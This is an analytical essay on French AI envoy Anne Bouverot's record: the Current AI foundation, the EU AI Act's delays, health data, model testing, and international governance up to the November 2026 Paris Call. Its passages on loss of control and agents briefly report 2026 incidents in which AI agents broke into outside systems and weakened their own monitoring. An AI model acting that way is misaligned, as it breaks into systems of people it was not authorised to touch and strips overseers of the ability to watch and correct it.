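The foundation was slow to start. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May, a closer partnership with Morocco in early July, and the search for a first chief executive two weeks later. Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, was chosen. Stanciuc wrote that by July 2026 commitments topped $400 million and the foundation had "just started spending".

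Almost a year and a half into the five years, Current AI had commitments for about 16% of its target, hardly more than at its launch. France had put in €100 million, a little over a quarter of the amount committed, so other governments would have to add nearly as much again to bring the public share to the half that Bouverot planned. The full $2.5 billion would still be tiny beside Stargate, the $500 billion private American project that Trump announced just before the summit. The money would probably achieve more if spent on neglected languages and scientific databases than on a race to build the largest models.

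DeepMind and Salesforce are among the backers, which is a little awkward for a foundation that wants to offer a public alternative to Big Tech. Bdeir answers, "They're not investors, they're funders". That addresses the worry about profit, but funders can still have influence because they can stop giving.

It is also unclear how outsiders get the money. Granted AI, which sells grant listings and so is not the strongest source, noted that the foundation's website gave no open calls, grant sizes or deadlines for 2026, and that the foundation had worked mostly through partnerships. Working through partnerships may suit a young organisation with few staff, but it favours groups that already have contacts, and Bouverot wanted to bring in people without them.

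### Learning from social media

Bouverot's best argument for acting early is a comparison with social media. She made it briefly to parliament in March 2024 and more fully, about children, in October 2025. She argues that a new product looks harmless at first. By the time the harm is obvious, huge numbers of people use it and a few powerful companies depend on it, so it is much harder to regulate. She therefore thinks governments should act while AI is "in its infancy".

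The same reasoning seems to apply to loss of control. If governments should act before a harm is obvious, then a lack of evidence in February 2025 was a poor reason to leave the subject off the agenda, because evidence was also lacking in the early years of social media. Bouverot wanted the Paris summit to work from scientific consensus, but she does not propose to wait for consensus on social media, even though researchers still disagree about how much it has damaged teenagers' mental health.

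The best reply is that social harms have a precedent. People have already watched one technology hurt children, so they have a fair idea of how another might. A company designs a product to hold attention, a lonely teenager comes to rely on it, and nobody notices when the conversation turns to suicide. A regulator can step in at several points in that sequence and check whether that helped. Loss of control has no precedent, and experts disagree about how it would happen, so early rules could easily target the wrong thing and use up effort that would have protected children.

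This is a good reason to be selective about early measures against loss of control, but a weak reason to take none. People can test models and report incidents without knowing the path in advance, and doing so is how they would discover it. Regulators can also now study the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems and weakened their own monitoring. Delay could also do far more harm here than it does with social media. A government that sets an age limit for social media twenty years too late still protects the next generation of children, but it may be impossible to undo a loss of control.

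## Regulation, company commitments and international governance

Bouverot wants governments to act early on AI's social harms, which would require someone to make companies cooperate. She has generally defended the AI Act when interviewers invited her to criticize it, but she has said little about its contents.

### What she has said about the AI Act

At the March 2024 hearing, Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament, asked whether the Act might hold France back. According to OPECST's minutes, Bouverot replied that the EU had adopted it and that the task now was to apply it in the most relevant and simplest way possible. She said this would take technical understanding, so regulators should talk to companies and researchers and be able to use good, independent public research. Independent research is important because a regulator who has to ask companies how their models work is in a weak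 position.

Four months later, Haddad asked Bouverot whether she was worried that Meta and Apple were holding AI products back from Europe. Bouverot told Washington AI Network that this was nothing new, since Google had done the same with Gemini, and that the companies only needed "a bit more time" to take the rules into account. She also argued that one European law was simpler for them than separate laws in Germany, France and Spain. That is a good argument as long as regulators in those countries interpret the law the same way.

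By late 2025 Bouverot was framing regulation as a matter of "balance". She told Context in October that Europe had to balance protection with innovation, and that its regulations provided the protection. In November she told the Indian news agency ANI that France was still looking for the right balance and that "nobody gives lessons to anyone", according to Lokmat Times' *India shows "same spirit" of finding balance between innovation, regulation in AI* (2025). Calling for balance leaves open which rules she would keep if she had to choose.

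The French government and Mistral both lobbied for softer rules while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, but that is not good evidence of Bouverot's own views. The hardest bargaining took place in late 2023, before she became envoy, and there is no sign that she took part.

### Health data

Bouverot's most specific proposal for lighter regulation was about medical records. In France, anyone who wanted to use health data to develop something for patients first needed authorisation. At the March 2024 hearing, she suggested abolishing this requirement. Researchers and companies would be responsible for following the rules, and the authorities would check afterwards. The Cnil, France's data protection authority, would continue to protect people's data, but it would have more resources and would also help innovators anticipate problems.

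Bouverot feared that other countries would otherwise develop the new tools and France would mostly use foreign ones. Senator Sonia de La Provôté had just objected that the Commission seemed to treat protection as a brake on progress. She thought it would be less of a brake if people planned for it.

Checking afterwards works well when people can correct a mistake, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. The proposal therefore depends on how often the Cnil inspects and how much data researchers can copy, and Bouverot gave no details on either. It also fits poorly with her view that the mistake with social media was to wait until the harm was obvious. But slow authorisation can also hurt patients by delaying a treatment they need.

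Better technology might ease the conflict. In February 2026 Bouverot praised an agreement between iSpirit, an Indian technology think tank, and France's Health Data Hub to share health data across borders while preserving privacy. She thought it would be a world first, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026).

### Where the Act stands in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). One reason was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were running late, as the French Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* explained.

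The European Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Under this text, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component, according to the Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Some changes make the law stricter. They ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also strengthen the European AI Office, which would supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and could carry out inspections. That would help Bouverot's case for one European law, since a company would deal with fewer national regulators.

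On this timetable, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but as of late 2026 the high-risk duties are still a year away.

Bouverot does not appear to have commented publicly on the delay. The French government supported it. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, said that uncertainties in the Act were slowing innovation and that Europe must not hinder its companies while the United States and China led the race, as Euronews (2025) reported. *Repenser le Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, argued that the simplification proposed in the wider package compromised people's rights and the coherence of the law.

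Bouverot's earlier remarks could support either side. She wanted the Act to be simple to apply, and it is hard to comply with a law whose technical standards do not exist yet. But she also defended the Act by saying that companies could adapt to it with a little time, and companies that have already adapted gain nothing from a late change of date.

### A chatbot and an airline

The high-risk rules are the part of the Act that best fits Bouverot's July 2024 view that chatbots are not critical systems and that the danger depends on how AI is used.

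Suppose a developer sells the same AI model to two customers. One uses it in a chatbot that helps people plan holidays, and the other, an airline, uses it to calculate how much fuel each plane should carry.

If the chatbot recommends a hotel that has closed, the harm is small, so use-based rules require its owner to do little more than tell people they are talking to a machine. An error in the airline's system could leave a plane short of fuel, so the airline should have to test the system on its own routes, keep records and have a trained person who can overrule it. In the EU, many of these requirements would come through aviation safety law, which the Parliament's June text also amends.

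That text narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically face the high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger anyone. The airline might describe its fuel calculator as a way to improve performance, but the calculator's failure would presumably endanger people.

Bouverot is right about much of this. It would be silly to hold a holiday chatbot to aviation standards, and the airline knows things the developer does not, such as what its staff do when a screen freezes.

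But the airline knows much less about the model itself. The model might invent a plausible figure whenever one is missing from its data. The chatbot would then have the same fault, as would every other product built on the model, and the developer is in the best position to find and fix it for everyone. Duties on the model give the developer a reason to look for such faults. They also give the airline documentation to work from and, for the most powerful models, require the developer to report serious incidents.

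The CrowdStrike outage, which prompted Bouverot's remark, is a good argument for such duties. The airlines' computers failed because their supplier had sent out a faulty update, not because the airlines had used the software in a reckless new way. The supplier could have caught the fault much more easily than every customer could have prepared for it.

Agents make the use even harder to determine. If the holiday chatbot can log in to accounts and write code, it can book the flight as well as recommend it. It might also find and exploit a security hole in the airline's booking system, although nobody chose that use. Rules on how the airline uses AI would not cover a stranger's agent. In similar incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' systems during tests.

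Use still matters, because whoever deploys an agent decides which passwords it gets. But a regulator also needs to know what the model tends to do with those passwords, which requires testing it. Bouverot has not opposed duties on models, and she wanted safety testing to continue. Her remark about chatbots was reasonable in July 2024, when most people used them to answer questions, but it is a poor guide to regulating agents.

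### Promises, standards and tests

Bouverot was already sceptical of company promises in July 2024, though critics accuse her of going easy on industry. She said then that governments had to stop adding voluntary commitments bit by bit. Haddad replied that "voluntary" basically meant nobody was checking, and asked how to turn the commitments into rules. Bouverot agreed that this was a problem, saying that without checks "you just maybe trust people or you don't know."

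Her solution was to set standards and have companies publish how well they meet them. Standards have an advantage over promises because they can specify what to measure and how. Two companies that promise to "manage" a risk may mean quite different things.

But Haddad had asked about rules, and companies can also ignore standards unless a law or a large customer requires them. Bouverot's years at GSMA may have made her too optimistic about this. Mobile phone manufacturers follow the industry's standards because their phones couldn't connect to the network otherwise, whereas an AI model still works if it doesn't meet a safety standard, and may even reach the market sooner. Standards also take time to write, as the delay to the AI Act showed.

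She explained that a model produces its answers statistically and does not always give the same one, so testers ask it a set of questions and check that the answers make sense. She compared this with medicine, where people do not always understand how a drug works but can test that it does what they want. A drug company, however, needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, which is a much stricter requirement than publishing a score. The comparison therefore supports stricter rules than the ones she proposed.

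Bouverot thought test results "absolutely should be open", except where national security was involved. Her examples of what to publish were privacy risks, how fast a model answers and how well it handles Spanish or French. She praised the public leaderboards on Hugging Face and those of Scale AI, an American company.

These results help buyers but give little information about catastrophic risk. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would mostly fall under her exception. The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of what worked would help an attacker. Still, a government could announce that a model had failed such a test without publishing the method. If it keeps everything secret, the public will learn nothing about whether a model is dangerous, even though it will know how fast the model is.

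Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped that more companies would sign the Seoul commitments, particularly in China, where only Zhipu had done so. He also wanted stronger ways to hold signatories to account, because "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words".

Bouverot replied to calls for new pledges by saying there were "already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies", and the plan for Paris was to make them compatible with each other and with existing regulation. That does not really answer Anderljung, since getting another Chinese company to sign an existing text adds no new commitment. The two were closer on accountability. Published results would be a form of follow-up, although neither explained what should happen to a company with bad results.

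### From a world organisation to coalitions

In its March 2024 report, the Commission proposed a world AI organisation, an international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" contribution to help poorer countries. Bouverot told parliament that month that France's upcoming summit could be an opportunity to promote world governance of AI.

Current AI is a rough successor to the fund, but the world organisation has none. Bouverot did not mention the organisation to Washington AI Network in July 2024, even when Haddad asked her how to create global rules. By then she hoped countries would align on the summit's main deliverables "as much as we can", and noted that nobody knew who would win the American election.

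The Paris summit ended with a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security.

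The American and British objections conflicted. The Trump administration would probably have rejected any declaration on governing AI. Britain's stated reasons were closer to those of critics who thought Bouverot had downgraded safety, so a stronger text on security might have won another important signature. That is far from certain, because Britain may also have been reluctant to break with Washington. China's signature was worth having, since no global system for governing AI can work without China.

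The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, criticised France for not yet having defined its alternative. The criticism seems fair. Bouverot was clear that she did not want another summit about danger or another round of promises, and she had her own project in public interest AI. But a foundation that pays for datasets does not govern the companies that build the most powerful models, and she had dropped the Commission's one big idea for governing them.

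By the India summit of February 2026, Bouverot had a more modest model of cooperation. In her speech there on 20 February, she said American and Chinese competition had pushed other countries into "coalitions of the willing", and she named France, India, Brazil, Japan, Germany and Canada. She also announced a translation tool for Indian languages and a contest to reduce AI's energy use. The Coalition for Sustainable AI now had a working group that France and India co-chaired.

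Coalitions like this can do useful things quickly because they don't have to wait for the American or Chinese government. They are much less suited to controlling catastrophic risk, since most of the companies building the most advanced models are American or Chinese.

In India, Bouverot spoke about safety, mainly for children. She had mentioned age limits for social media in October, and she now called for stronger age verification and a fight against cyberbullying. She said innovation and protection "can and must go hand in hand". According to the Digital Watch transcript, she mentioned neither the AI Act nor loss of control. *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that Narendra Modi called for responsible frameworks to govern AI that week, and that President Macron joined the calls for safety.

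### The Paris Call

France returned to the subject of loss of control nine months later, when Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, covering misuse and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

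The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the list was still open, which probably explains the extra countries.

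More importantly, China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so in this respect the Call moved away from the wider participation that Anderljung wanted.

Parts of it closely resemble what Bouverot had proposed in 2024. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository. Her proposal also combined standards with open results and made much the same exception for secrets. The agreement extends this approach beyond speed and languages to include the gravest risks.

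But the Call is also another set of voluntary commitments, which she had said governments should stop producing. The French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will presumably have a large say in when that is.

It is unclear whether Bouverot worked on the Call. As France's AI envoy, she probably had some involvement, but the signatories were heads of government and chief executives, and she does not appear to have spoken about it publicly.

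The world organisation that her Commission proposed in March 2024 still does not exist. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the head of the United Nations urged countries to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).
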